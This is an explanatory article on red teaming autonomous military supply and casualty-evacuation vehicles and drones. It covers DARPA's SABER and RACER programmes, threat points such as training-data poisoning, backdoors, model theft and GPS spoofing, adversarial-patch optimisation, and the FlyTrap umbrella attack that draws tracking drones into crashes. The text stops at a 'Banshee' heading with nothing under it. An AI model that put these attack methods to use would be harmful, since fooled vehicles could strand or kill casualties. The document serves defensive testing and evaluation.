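# Red teaming of autonomous ground vehicles and drones for military supply and casualty evacuation

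## The vehicles, how they find their way, and what a red team does

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no driver on board, and a drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Armies are buying both to carry ammunition, food and water forward to their troops and to bring wounded soldiers back. Many still need a person to operate them remotely, but a growing number steer themselves, using software that has learned from examples to tell a trail from a boulder in camera images and laser measurements. This software makes mistakes, and an enemy who understands it can try to cause them. In red teaming, an army's own specialists play that enemy to find weaknesses while the army can still fix them.

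Nathaniel Bastian manages SABER, a programme of red-team field exercises at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he gave casualty evacuation and resupply as examples of work that unmanned vehicles can take over from soldiers, and argued that thorough red teaming must come before full-scale deployment. To judge that argument, readers need some knowledge of how the vehicles find their way, because an adversary can corrupt only the steps that a vehicle performs.

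### Supply and casualty evacuation

Casualty evacuation means moving the wounded on whatever vehicle is available, while medical evacuation uses dedicated medical transport. A cargo robot with a stretcher on its deck therefore performs casualty evacuation.

*Autonomous Platforms for Casualty Evacuation* (Nichols, 2024), a survey for the US Department of Defense, explains the military reasoning for these vehicles. US planners expect a war against an equally well-equipped enemy to bring very large numbers of wounded, contested skies that hold back rescue aircraft, and long waits for treatment. An uncrewed vehicle can fetch a casualty without putting more soldiers at risk. The survey covers land vehicles such as the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport (S-MET), a US Army load carrier, and the THeMIS, a tracked vehicle from Milrem Robotics. The aircraft it covers range from the K-MAX, a cargo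 helicopter, to new electric aircraft that take off vertically.

Nichols sees a strong trend towards multipurpose vehicles, especially where supply and casualty transport overlap. The same vehicle can take ammunition forward and bring a wounded soldier back, using the same navigation software both ways. Errors matter more with a casualty aboard, because a soldier on a stretcher cannot leave a stalled vehicle and even a safe detour delays treatment, whereas an army can send a second load of water. Nichols considers it unsettled whether unsupervised transport of a casualty would be appropriate at all, and how a vehicle would find, pick up and load one.

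### Degrees of autonomy

The operator of a remotely controlled vehicle watches video from it and steers it by radio. No learned model chooses the route, so the radio link is the obvious target for an adversary.

In waypoint following, the vehicle drives through a list of coordinates from the operator while a person supervises, ready to take over. Engineers call this supervisor "on the loop". In the extreme case, the vehicle does not sense its surroundings at all. In the experiments of *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size Polaris off-road vehicle drove itself across rough ground with a combined satellite and inertial positioning unit as its only sensor. The researchers had supplied the terrain and obstacles beforehand as a 3D model. A deceptive pattern painted on a rock would not have affected that vehicle, but a false satellite signal or a ditch dug after the model was made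 could have had a large effect.

In self-directed navigation, the operator sets a goal and the vehicle plans its own route from sensor data. The route depends on the vehicle's learned perception, so an adversary can change it by corrupting that perception.

A single trip can mix these modes. In the *TravSUITE* tests of a self-driving all-terrain vehicle (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026), when a safety operator had to intervene, the operator drove the vehicle past the obstacle by remote control and then switched the autonomy back on. A completed mission is therefore weak evidence about a robot's perception unless we also know which modes it used.

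Jamming gives designers a reason to make vehicles more autonomous. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to prospective contractors, describes work to add AI to drones so that they can finish a mission after electronic attack has cut off the human operator. This countermeasure makes the drone less dependent on a radio link but introduces a dependence on perception.

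### An off-road autonomy stack, step by step

The autonomy stack is the chain of software that turns sensor readings into a position, a map, a route and driving commands. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) explains that off road, the whole stack has to run on the vehicle because satellite positioning and communications are often unreliable there. The paper's test vehicle is a one-fifth-scale truck that drives itself over rocks and ruts at 6 to 10 metres per second.

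*RoadRunner* (Frey, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes a full-size example. X-Racer, a research stack from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, drives a modified Polaris buggy at up to 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour) towards a set of goal positions, without GPS or a precise prior map.

The buggy carries four colour cameras and three LiDARs, which measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses and produce a cloud of 3D points. The software's first task is localisation, in which it keeps a running estimate of how the vehicle has moved by comparing successive laser scans and combining the result with acceleration and rotation readings. Full SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) would also build a map and correct it globally. Rana and colleagues leave that out of their fast loop because the controller mainly needs a quick local estimate. They correct the position separately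 when a prior map or satellite signal is available.

Next, a neural network classifies the terrain by labeling the camera images with classes such as trail, ground, vegetation, rock and sky. It learned these classes from hand-annotated images and scenes rendered by a simulator.

The stack then attaches the labels to the laser points and sorts the points into a 3D map that moves with the vehicle. The map is 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 30 metres high, and is divided into 20-centimetre cubes, or voxels. Hand-written rules convert it into a height map of the ground. One rule can leave out foliage more than 2.5 metres up, so that the vehicle can drive under a tree.

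From the height map the stack calculates traversability, its estimate of how safely the vehicle can cross each patch of ground. Slope, roughness, holes and obstacles all add risk. Because the measurements are uncertain, each cell of the map has a range of possible costs, and the software condenses that range into one number between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). It uses the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst part of the range:

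CVaR(α) = average of C, given that C is at or above its α-quantile

where C is the uncertain cost. With α = 0 this is the ordinary average. With α = 0.8 it is the average over the worst fifth of the possibilities, so a cell about which the software is unsure becomes expensive.

The route planner simulates many candidate sequences of steering and throttle, scores each against the cost map, and favours those that score best. X-Racer does this 30 times a second, planning five seconds ahead, and excludes any path that would make the vehicle roll over or hit something. Vehicle control turns the chosen path into movements of the steering, throttle and brake.

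An error early in this chain affects every later step. In Bastian's presentation, a red team would directly affect localisation, terrain classification and the voxel map, and indirectly degrade the vehicle's controls, speed and safety.

The details of a design determine which errors are possible. X-Racer uses a camera label only where the laser has also returned a point, so a hazard that appears only in the image never reaches the map. Likewise, a forgery that exists only in the image should not create a false obstacle in empty space, but it might change the label of a real object. X-Racer is also slow. It takes more than half a second to rate the ground after sensing it, and at top speed the vehicle travels 7.5 metres in that time. Frey and colleagues trained a single network to estimate heights and traversability directly from sensor data, which cut the delay to 140 milliseconds, or about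 2 metres of travel, and roughly halved the error in the traversability estimate. However, engineers lose some of the intermediate results they could have checked for faults.

### How one wrong cell changes a route

A small calculation shows how a perception error becomes a driving error. Jia, Li and How (2025), in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability*, use a common rule for the cost of moving between neighbouring cells:

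cost of a step = average cost of the two cells × distance between their centres

Take nine cells, each one metre across, with these true costs:

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Centre | 0.2 (start) | 0.2 (grass) | 0.2 (goal) |
| South | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The straight route has two steps of one metre, each at an average cost of 0.2, for a total of 0.40. The best detour runs diagonally through the northern middle cell. It has two steps of 1.41 metres, each at an average cost of 0.25, for a total of 0.71, so the vehicle goes straight.

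If the software mistakes the grass for a rock and gives the cell a cost of 0.9, the straight route appears to cost 1.10. The planner then sends the vehicle north, over a path 41% longer. The opposite mistake is worse. If the cell holds a rock, which should cost 0.9, and the software mistakes it for grass, the planner still computes a cost of 0.40 for the straight route and drives the vehicle into the rock.

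In this grid, the route changes if the grass is misread as anything above about 0.51, so a reading of 0.52 changes it but one of 0.5 does not. The size of a perception error is therefore a poor guide to its consequences, and an experiment that counts only how often a classifier errs does not show what the vehicle would have done.

Both mistakes happen without an enemy. Jia and colleagues note that maps built mainly from the shape of the terrain may give tall grass a cost similar to that of rocks. Triest and colleagues saw the dangerous mistake on a snowy 1.4-kilometre course, where their vehicle met traffic cones, which were not in its training data. One version of the software gave the cones too low a cost and planned a path straight through them. Another could not distinguish them well enough from the tall vegetation alongside. A version that added the CVaR calculation drove around them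 and finished the course without a collision, while each of the other three versions tested had one or two. It was also a little slower than the same software without CVaR, at 4.5 metres per second against 4.8. The ranking is tentative because there was only one course and there were few collisions. It is fairly clear, though, that the problem was an unfamiliar object getting a low cost, and an adversary would look for such objects.

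At 10 metres per second, a two-second planning horizon covers only 20 metres. Rana and colleagues observe that an error in the cost map makes a fast vehicle crash, whereas a slower one would only take a detour.

### How a drone's stack differs

Drones follow the same general sequence with fewer sensors and more freedom of movement. In Bastian's presentation of the two kinds of system that SABER planned to test, the ground vehicle has ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, LiDAR, radar and a vegetation index computed from reflected light. The drone has an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one. When a bidder asked whether the drone would really have no GPS, officials replied in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that these were only examples. They also advised bidders to assume a small onboard model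 that interprets sensor data, and no large generative model. The comparison fits small drones best, because a cargo helicopter has room for much more equipment.

A ground vehicle can use a laser measurement to check a misleading camera image, but a drone with only one camera has no second sensor to check against. But terrain confines a ground vehicle to paths that an adversary can predict, while a drone can approach from any direction, so a pattern meant to fool it has to work from many angles and heights. A drone also doesn't need to judge whether it can drive over the ground, though it does need to assess the ground where it lands with its cargo or patient.

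### RACER

The largest public body of results on autonomous military driving comes from Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), a DARPA programme that started in 2021. DARPA (2022) gave its goal as off-road driving "at, or beyond, human-driven speeds". The programme also aimed to build a software stack that users could install on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. Carnegie Mellon University, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the University of Washington wrote competing versions, and DARPA lent them identical vehicles so that differences in performance would come from the software.

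The third experiment took place in March 2023 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. According to DARPA's *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023), the teams completed more than 55 driverless runs and covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, averaging 10 miles per hour with peaks of about 25. For the first time, some vehicles had nobody inside, and a safety operator watched from a chase vehicle.

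Later that year the programme moved to Texas, to terrain the teams had never driven on and had no sensor data for. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports that the two-ton wheeled vehicles completed more than 30 successful runs there and drove over 150 miles with no one on board, at up to 30 miles per hour and with equivalent results at night. A new 12-ton tracked vehicle also covered more than 30 miles, but in a route-following mode that tested its mobility and low-level control, so its mileage doesn't show that it can navigate on its own.

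Stuart Young, the programme manager, says the vehicles could drive without GPS or prepared maps because their software predicts terrain it cannot yet see. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) compares this to a driver who crests a hill expecting the road to continue, but slows down on seeing a badly parked car and a cluster of cones. When the software has little evidence, or the evidence is unusual, it makes the vehicle more cautious. This is sensible engineering, but an adversary may be able to slow the vehicle, without causing a crash, by keeping the software uncertain. Young also says that retraining for a new environment now takes a day instead of weeks.

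Soldiers used the vehicles in the last events. In October 2025, an Army engineer brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, used the heavy vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a lane through a minefield. In November, a cavalry regiment at Fort Irwin sent the lighter vehicles on long-range reconnaissance in a live exercise against other troops. An eighth and final experiment, also at Fort Irwin, tested the perception software. The events show that soldiers could use the system, but they show much less about how often it fails, because DARPA's announcement gives no distances, speeds or intervention counts. The announcement also describes no attempt to deceive the vehicles' perception.

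In January 2026 DARPA declared the stack ready for transition. *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* (Inside Unmanned Systems) describes this as a handoff from DARPA's experiments to the Army, the Marine Corps and industry. Two companies, Field AI and Overland AI, are continuing part of the work. Overland AI, which grew out of the University of Washington's team, won a production contract worth about $20 million from the Marine Corps in June. *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026) reports that the order is for about a dozen vehicles, due in roughly nine months. They will go to the Corps's ground-based air defence, where their first task will be to resupply the other vehicles in the unit (Williams, 2026, *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*). Byron Boots, Overland's chief executive, told Seck that Army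 airborne troops had already used the company's vehicles for resupply in exercises, and that the technology was mature. Boots has a commercial interest in calling it mature, although the order gives his claim some support. In October the company unveiled the IBEX, a vehicle with a 2,000-pound payload that the Marine Corps had selected (Schlosser, 2026, *Overland AI unveils IBEX, a new autonomous ground vehicle*).

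### What a red team adds to ordinary testing

DARPA's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), defines an AI red team as a group of experts who look for vulnerabilities in the AI-related parts of a system by emulating a potential adversary. The blue team builds or operates the system. When the two teams face each other under conditions close to real use, the exercise is a form of operational test and evaluation.

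RACER's mileage is the product of a different method. A reliability test samples the conditions that a vehicle is likely to meet and estimates how often it fails. A red team searches the conditions that an adversary could bring about and looks for the one that does the most harm. If L(x) is the loss under condition x, the two methods estimate different quantities:

reliability test: the average of L(x), with x drawn from ordinary conditions

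red team: the maximum of L(x), over every x within the adversary's reach

A vehicle that rarely fails in ordinary test runs may still fail often against an enemy. Suppose it completes 300 independent runs without a failure. We can then be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1% for runs of that kind. But suppose one unusual object by the trail would make it fail every time, and none of the 300 runs included that object. An enemy who discovers the object can place it on every supply route, and the 1% no longer applies. Driving on unfamiliar ground in Texas made RACER's sample harder and more informative, but nobody had arranged that ground to defeat the software.

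Red teaming has the opposite weakness, because one successful attack proves that a failure is possible without showing how often an enemy could cause it. An unsuccessful search may only mean that the team lacked time, skill or information. Information is the easiest of these to specify, and researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker has. The first three definitions below follow *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), and the last follows *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which uses the term "no-box".

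| Access level | What the attacker knows of the model | Who might be in this position |
|---|---|---|
| White box | Everything, including its structure and parameters | An insider, or the designer testing the worst case |
| Gray box | A limited part, such as some of the training data | Someone with a partial leak |
| Black box | Nothing of the inside, but can feed it inputs and see its outputs | The buyer of a commercial copy |
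| Hidden box | Neither training data nor outputs, only some examples it probably gets right | An enemy watching from a distance |

An attacker who starts at one level of access can sometimes gain the advantages of a higher one. With black-box access, an attacker can query the model many times, train a substitute on its outputs, and design an attack on the substitute. Such attacks often work on the original too, because models that solve the same task tend to share weaknesses. Capturing a vehicle could also give direct access to the model to an attacker who had only observed the vehicle from a distance.

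SABER's red team is to work at all four levels. Most earlier research did not, and researchers often assumed full access to the model and perfect control over its inputs. RAND, the US policy research organisation, calls white-box attacks a best-case scenario for the attacking side. A system that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand one who knows less and has the same means. But a successful white-box attack doesn't show that an enemy in the field could have done the same. A successful hidden-box attack is much stronger evidence of danger, while a failed one is only weak evidence of safety because the next attacker may know more.

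## Threat analysis: where an adversary can interfere

The easiest way for a red team to decide where to start looking is to do a threat analysis on paper. Engineers follow information through the system and ask, at each stage, what an adversary would have to reach and what error would follow. They can do this from a design, before anyone has built the vehicle. The analysis is weak evidence because it shows only that an attack is conceivable and which conditions it depends on.

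### Eight points of interference

In his March 2025 presentation, Bastian marked eight points of interference on a diagram of a typical military AI system. The diagram covers more than the vehicle. Sensors record the surroundings, a database stores the recordings, developers train a model on a selection of them, and a delivery system sends the model to the vehicle, where it interprets new sensor data. Bastian's labels are short and general, so the table applies them to a self-driving supply vehicle.

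| Point of interference | What the adversary must reach | Error that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, during data collection | Ground where the army records training data | The model learns a false rule, such as that a certain marking means open trail |
| Sensors | A position within sight or radio range, or the sensor's electronics | The vehicle measures a false distance, image or position |
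| Feed from sensor to database | The link or software that carries recordings off the vehicle | Corrupt recordings enter later training |
| Stored data | The database, or a person with access to it | The model performs badly on terrain of the adversary's choosing |
| The model itself | The training computers, the finished file or its delivery channel | Every vehicle that receives the model has the same hidden fault |
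| Feed to the running model | The data path on board the vehicle | Sensor data arrive late, altered or not at all |
| Probing | The model's outputs, or a captured copy | No immediate error, but the adversary can design a better attack |
| Backdoor trigger or adversarial patch | A place that the vehicle's sensors will cover | The model misreads an object or a patch of ground |

Some of these attacks disturb a journey in progress. Others change what the model learns and may have no effect for months.

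An adversary with access to ground where the army's vehicles make recordings can poison training data through the terrain, without access to a computer. But the attack works only if developers train on those recordings. When a bidder asked whether the blue team in SABER would definitely do so, DARPA gave no guarantee. Fast retraining could make the attack easier. If an army can adapt its software to new terrain in a day, as Stuart Young says of RACER, developers may train on recordings from contested ground before anyone has inspected them closely.

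An adversary with access to the database can be more selective. DARPA's call for bids describes an intruder who alters training data so that the model performs worse in one environment but still does well on test ranges. Ordinary reliability testing would miss this.

*DASH* (2025), a study of human-machine teams, describes a similar risk in training. An adversary plants a backdoor by tampering with the calculation that measures the model's errors, while leaving normal performance intact. The study also identifies people as a target, which Bastian's eight points omit. An adversary may win an analyst's trust or offer money, and a deceived supervisor can override software that has interpreted the scene correctly.

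Sensors that check one another make it harder for an adversary to interfere during a journey, and DARPA told bidders that the red team would need to consider effects on several sensors. The RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) recommends combining data from different sensors to make attacks more expensive. However, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a specially shaped object can mislead cameras and laser sensors together.

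### Four families of vector

An attack vector is the adversary's way in, and an attack effect is the resulting error in the AI's output. DARPA sorts vectors into four families:

- **Physical** vectors change something the vehicle will sense, for example by placing an object beside a trail.
- **Adversarial AI** vectors use calculation to find inputs that the model will misread.
- **Cyber** vectors use computers and networks to copy or alter data, software or the model.
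- **Electronic warfare** vectors use radio waves, light or other directed energy to disturb or deceive sensors.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than the calculated inputs that much academic work emphasises, provided that the attacker already has cyber access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) likewise calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. The need for prior access is important here because a vehicle that drives with its radio off gives an intruder little to connect to, although the databases and training computers that support it may be easier to reach.

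Each family also tends to lack something that another can supply. A calculated pattern has no effect until someone prints it and puts it where the camera will see it. An intruder may be able to copy a model but not change what a particular vehicle sees. DARPA therefore asks its red team to build "AI kill chains", sequences of steps from one or more vectors that end in an attack effect. For example, the team might copy a model from a computer, use the copy to calculate a misleading pattern, print the pattern and place it along the route. DARPA will not give the team passwords or model parameters at the start, so the team must gain access as part of the attack. According to Bastian, nobody had yet combined all four families in this way.

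An attack that chains several vectors can reach targets that no single vector can, but a defender can stop it by reliably blocking any one necessary step. If copying the model, designing a pattern that works and placing it on the right route each had an independent 50% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed 12.5% of the time. This is a good reason to test whole chains, because a test that gives the red team the model at the start skips the copying step, where the attack might have failed.

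A chain may also have to continue after the first error. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) considers an attacker who tries to stop a self-driving car by making its camera software detect an obstacle that isn't there. A cautious car stops, but a car tuned to keep moving drives round the false obstacle, even though the attack on the camera succeeded. To stop that car, the attacker would need to simulate a blockage across several lanes.

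Choi and colleagues describe the car as a set of states, such as keeping lane, decelerating, passing, parking and stopped. In each state, the attacker chooses an action and has some chance of forcing it:

chance of reaching a given next state = α × (1 if the forced action leads there, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × normal chance of going there

where α is the chance that the attack works. Standard methods for planning under uncertainty then give the attacker's best choice in every state.

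An attacker's best first step can depend on weaknesses that matter only later in the attack. Suppose an attacker can make a car decelerate with probability 0.9 and then make it stop with probability 0.2. The attacker can also make it begin parking with probability 0.5 and then make it stop with probability 0.6. If we ignore normal behaviour and repeated attempts, the first route works 18% of the time and the second 30%, so the attacker should start with parking, even though that step is harder. A defender who tested only the lane-keeping software would probably protect the wrong part of the system.

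The model is preliminary. It assumes that the attacker knows all the car's states and rules, and it leaves out attacks that cause some third, unintended action. Choi and colleagues have not tried it on a real vehicle. An off-road planner that scores thousands of possible paths is also harder to reduce to a handful of states.

### Attacks on the AI and attacks on the vehicle

An enemy can also stop a supply vehicle without attacking its AI, by shooting it, mining the road or jamming the operator's radio. Bastian classifies attacks by effect rather than vector, so a cyber or electronic attack is in SABER's scope only if it corrupts the AI's output.

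Under DARPA's call for bids, for example, the red team may break into a computer and change a model's parameters or sensor input to make the vehicle steer wrongly, but it may not take over the steering directly. DARPA also excluded cyber attacks on the blue team's command-and-control nodes, but it accepted tampering with the software environment in which a model runs. It also accepted attacks that leave the AI's output correct by some objective measure, as long as the attack harms the operation as intended.

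Distinguishing attacks on a vehicle's AI from other attacks is useful because they need different remedies. Encrypting a radio link won't keep a misleading object beside the trail from fooling a vision model, nor will retraining the model restore a severed link. But an enemy can use either kind of attack. RAND warns that techniques other than adversarial AI can be more practical and more effective, so a vehicle that withstands an AI red team may still be easy to stop by other means.

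Jamming and deception can also reinforce each other. Jamming the operator's link is ordinary electronic warfare, but it may leave the vehicle to continue on its own perception with no operator to correct it. An adversary who has prepared a deceptive object would want to jam the link just before the vehicle reaches the object.

### What an error costs, by job

The same error can have very different consequences depending on what the vehicle is carrying. A lost or delayed load can usually be replaced, although a unit that has run out of ammunition may not be able to wait.

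A diverted load is worse than a lost one because the enemy may receive it. Sharifi and colleagues describe how false satellite signals can lead a drone gradually off its route and into hostile territory, where the enemy can capture it. They write that visual deception can also cause deliveries to the wrong place and unsafe landings, for instance when a false marking keeps the software from correctly recognizing a landing pad.

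For a wounded passenger, who usually can't take the controls, delay alone can do harm. Consider a 12-kilometre journey:

at 5 metres per second: 12,000 ÷ 5 = 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes

at 2 metres per second: 12,000 ÷ 2 = 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes

An attack that makes the vehicle drive more cautiously adds an hour to the journey, which may be fatal for a casualty who is bleeding internally, even though the vehicle arrives undamaged and its decisions all look prudent. If the attack slows the vehicle over only the last 3 kilometres, the journey takes 55 minutes.

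SABER measures attacks on ground vehicles by the reduction in average speed, which fits this kind of harm fairly well, but attacks that cause the same reduction can expose a vehicle to different risks. A vehicle that drives normally but stands still for an hour also averages 2 metres per second over the 12 kilometres, and it is an easier target while stopped.

A drone's safety response can put it at risk. Sharifi and colleagues explain that many small drones hover, land or return home when they lose satellite positioning. Hovering leaves them exposed, and returning home may require the signal they have just lost.

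### Vehicles that reveal the troops they support

The vehicles' movements can show an adversary where the troops are going, so the adversary may not need to interfere with the vehicles. *Red Cell Analysis for Mobile Networked Control Systems* (Wigington, 2021), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tested this idea by building the forecasting software that an enemy might use. "Red cell" means analysis from the enemy's side.

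The data came from an experiment in November 2017 on San Clemente Island, California, in which a naval special warfare team landed and crossed the island towards a target. Douglas Horner, who co-supervised the thesis, reports that four unmanned aircraft, two surface vessels and two underwater vehicles took part in support. The control software in this line of research chooses positions for the vehicles by maximising a weighted sum:

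value of a set of positions = a × sensing benefit + b × strength of the communications network, with a + b = 1

The vehicles position themselves to support the team, so their positions contain information about where the team is. Wigington tried to infer the team's location from the vehicles' positions.

The method has two stages. First, the software forecasts the paths of three aircraft, two surface vessels and a destroyer from their past movements. Then it converts those forecasts into a forecast for the troops, using a relationship it learned from earlier recordings of both. In the simpler version, this relationship is a weighted sum for each map coordinate:

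team's coordinate = b₁ × first aircraft's + b₂ × third aircraft's + b₃ × first surface vessel's

A second version used neural networks for both stages. Both versions sampled positions every two minutes and forecast 24 minutes ahead.

On the recordings from the island, the simple version missed the team's actual path by 696 metres on average, and the neural version by 2,940 metres. Wigington still considered the neural version better at revealing the team's intentions. Once he moved its forecast to the correct starting point, it followed the team's original planned route and ended at the target. The team had gone another way to avoid a runway, for safety. However, Wigington made the adjustment afterwards and knew the plan, which an enemy would not know.

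The neural version did much better on a second set of data, with a new route and target. *Red Cell Analysis of a Mobile Networked Control System*, by Wigington, Yoshida and Horner, reports an average error of 39 metres and a maximum of 75. However, the vehicle positions in this set were simulated and came from the same family of control software as the model's training data.

Wigington's assumptions also favor the enemy, who has time-stamped records of where the troops and vehicles were in an earlier operation and can track the vehicles above the water throughout the new one. The island limited the routes the team could take. The study makes it plausible that vehicles positioned by a predictable rule can give away a plan, but it doesn't show how accurately a real enemy could infer the plan.

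Supply vehicles may reveal more than the vehicles in the study because they travel to the troops themselves, so an enemy could find the troops by following one, without any forecast. To counter forecasting, Wigington proposes running the enemy's analysis during the mission so that commanders can change the vehicles' courses when they become too predictable, though the new courses may be somewhat worse for sensing or communication.

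### What remains untested on small drones

The January 2026 survey by Sharifi and colleagues pairs attacks on drones with defences and records how little testing many of those defences have had. This record is useful because the pairing, which is usual in threat analyses, can make the problem seem under control. The survey covers drones under 55 pounds (about 25 kilograms), mainly in civil use, so its findings apply better to small deliveries than to aircraft that could carry a casualty.

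Researchers have tested most defences against visual deception on fixed image sets or in controlled laboratories. They have tried few on real drone hardware, where vibration blurs the picture and a small processor must interpret it in time to steer. Most tests of defences against physical patches took place in simulation or in laboratories that cannot reproduce outdoor conditions or the wear on materials. Shadows, fog, rain and lens flare can also resemble an attack and cause false alarms.

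The survey found no standard benchmark for comparing defences against jamming, and none for physical attacks on the vision of small drones. Researchers choose their own jammers, conditions and measures, so a good result for one defence is weak evidence that it is better than another. Attacks on small drones rarely appear in public databases of security flaws, which makes it hard to estimate how common they are.

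Perhaps the most serious gap in the research is that most studies count a detector's mistakes without tracing their effect through the autopilot to see whether the drone would have hit something or landed in the wrong place. The earlier grid example showed that the number of mistakes is a poor guide to their consequences.

Cross-checking sensors also fails if an adversary falsifies the satellite and inertial measurements so that they agree. Without satellite positioning, the inertial sensors on a small drone can keep a useful position estimate for only seconds or minutes, depending on their quality. Some military drones use encrypted satellite signals and carry more sensors, so they may be less vulnerable than the survey suggests, but their developers would have to test them to show this.

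### Possibilities and likelihoods

To decide how much to spend on a threat, an army would ideally estimate its expected loss:

expected loss = chance that an enemy tries the attack × chance that it works × loss if it works

Threat analysis identifies the attacks and gives a rough idea of the last term, but it provides almost no information about the first two. A long list of attacks may mean that a system is dangerous, or only that its analysts were thorough, and the eight points in Bastian's diagram do not carry equal risk.

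DARPA's *SABER* programme page describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown, because nobody has demonstrated attacks on it in operational settings. The call for bids treats earlier laboratory results as an upper bound on how well such attacks work, and leaves open whether they would work as well in the field. Experiments can estimate how likely an attack is to work under stated conditions, but estimating how likely an enemy is to try it requires intelligence about that enemy.

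## Experiments on cameras and visual tracking

Researchers have measured how often attacks on cameras work, using recorded and simulated images, test benches and drones in flight. Attacks that work on a screen often work less well outdoors, and knowing why helps in judging which attacks could threaten a supply drone or vehicle.

### How an attacker finds an adversarial patch

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a model misread the object it covers or stands beside. An attacker with white-box access finds one by repeated correction on a computer. The software pastes a random pattern into a picture, runs the model, and calculates how a small change in each colour would affect the model's error. It then changes the colours so that the error grows, and repeats this thousands of times. In symbols, the attacker looks for the pattern δ that will

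maximise E[ L( f( t(x, δ) ), y ) ], with x drawn from D and t drawn from T

Here x is a picture from a collection D, and t pastes the pattern into it under one combination of viewing angle, distance and lighting from a range T. The model is f, the correct answer is y, and the loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. E is the average over pictures and conditions. Engineers call this method expectation over transformation.

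The averaging helps a pattern keep working outdoors, where the attacker controls neither the sun nor the camera. Suppose pattern A causes a loss of 0.9 from overhead at noon, but only 0.1 from a slightly different angle and 0.1 in evening light. Pattern B causes a loss of 0.6 in all three conditions. An attacker who optimised only for the overhead view at noon would choose A. But A's average loss over the three conditions is 0.37 and B's is 0.6, so an attacker who averages would choose B, which still works when the drone drifts or the light changes.

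Real printers and cameras add further limits, which attackers can include as penalties. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a detector that finds cars in aerial pictures, and minimised this sum:

detector's highest confidence + a × unprintable colours + b × abrupt changes of colour

The weights a and b set how much attack strength the attacker gives up for a pattern that a printer can reproduce and a camera can resolve.

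A pattern that has to work across many vehicles and altitudes is also less effective in each image. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this with a model that labels every pixel of an aerial image. When they fitted a separate pattern to each of 24 images, the model lost 47% of the vehicle pixels that the pattern did not cover. With a single pattern for all vehicles and altitudes, it lost only 6.5% of those pixels, or 3.0% when they restricted the pattern to printable designs. When a model misses a vehicle in an example image, the pattern may therefore have been fitted to that image alone, which an attacker in the field could not do in advance.

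### FlyTrap: drawing a drone closer

Some drones follow a person and keep a constant distance. Their tracking software draws a box around the person in each frame, and the drone flies forward when the box shrinks and back when it grows. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploited this rule with a patterned umbrella. When the person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the tracker's box shrinks to a small part of the pattern, and the drone flies closer to restore the box's size.

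The geometry of a simple camera gives the distance at which it stops:

final distance = λ × r × starting distance

where λ is the size of the umbrella divided by the size of the person, and r is the length of the false box divided by the length of the umbrella. With λ = 0.6 and r = 0.5, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at 3.6 metres. Xie and colleagues also designed patterns in which the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches, by simulating the approach during the optimisation.

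The researchers first pasted the patterns into recorded video and tested four trackers with white-box access. On average across strict and lenient criteria, the patterns succeeded in 53.6% of frames, compared with 36.0% for an umbrella showing a photograph of the person. With a new person in a new place, the rates fell to 34.0% for the patterns and 12.6% for the photograph.

For the white-box physical test, the researchers built their own drone, but for safety someone carried it forward, instead of flying it, until the box had returned to its original size. They ran each pattern from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, and every run brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun. Several runs started within 9 metres, so this result is less informative than whether the drone came within half a metre, close enough to hit. The two patterns designed for a continuing approach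 brought it that close in all seven runs, and the four simpler patterns never did. Seven successes out of seven put the true rate above about 65%, with 95% confidence, for that person and place.

The researchers then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without access to their software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started at 12 metres and never crashed, but it came within 9 metres in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir, two lighter drones that follow at about 2 metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights respectively. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, so the pattern was responsible.

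However, only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern looked roughly like a standing person, and it was one of the simpler designs that had failed to bring the white-box drone within half a metre. The patterns that worked best on a known tracker depended on that tracker's details and transferred poorly to others. An attacker who has captured a drone and copied its model could therefore do much more than one who has only watched it fly.

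### Banshee: moving the camera with sound

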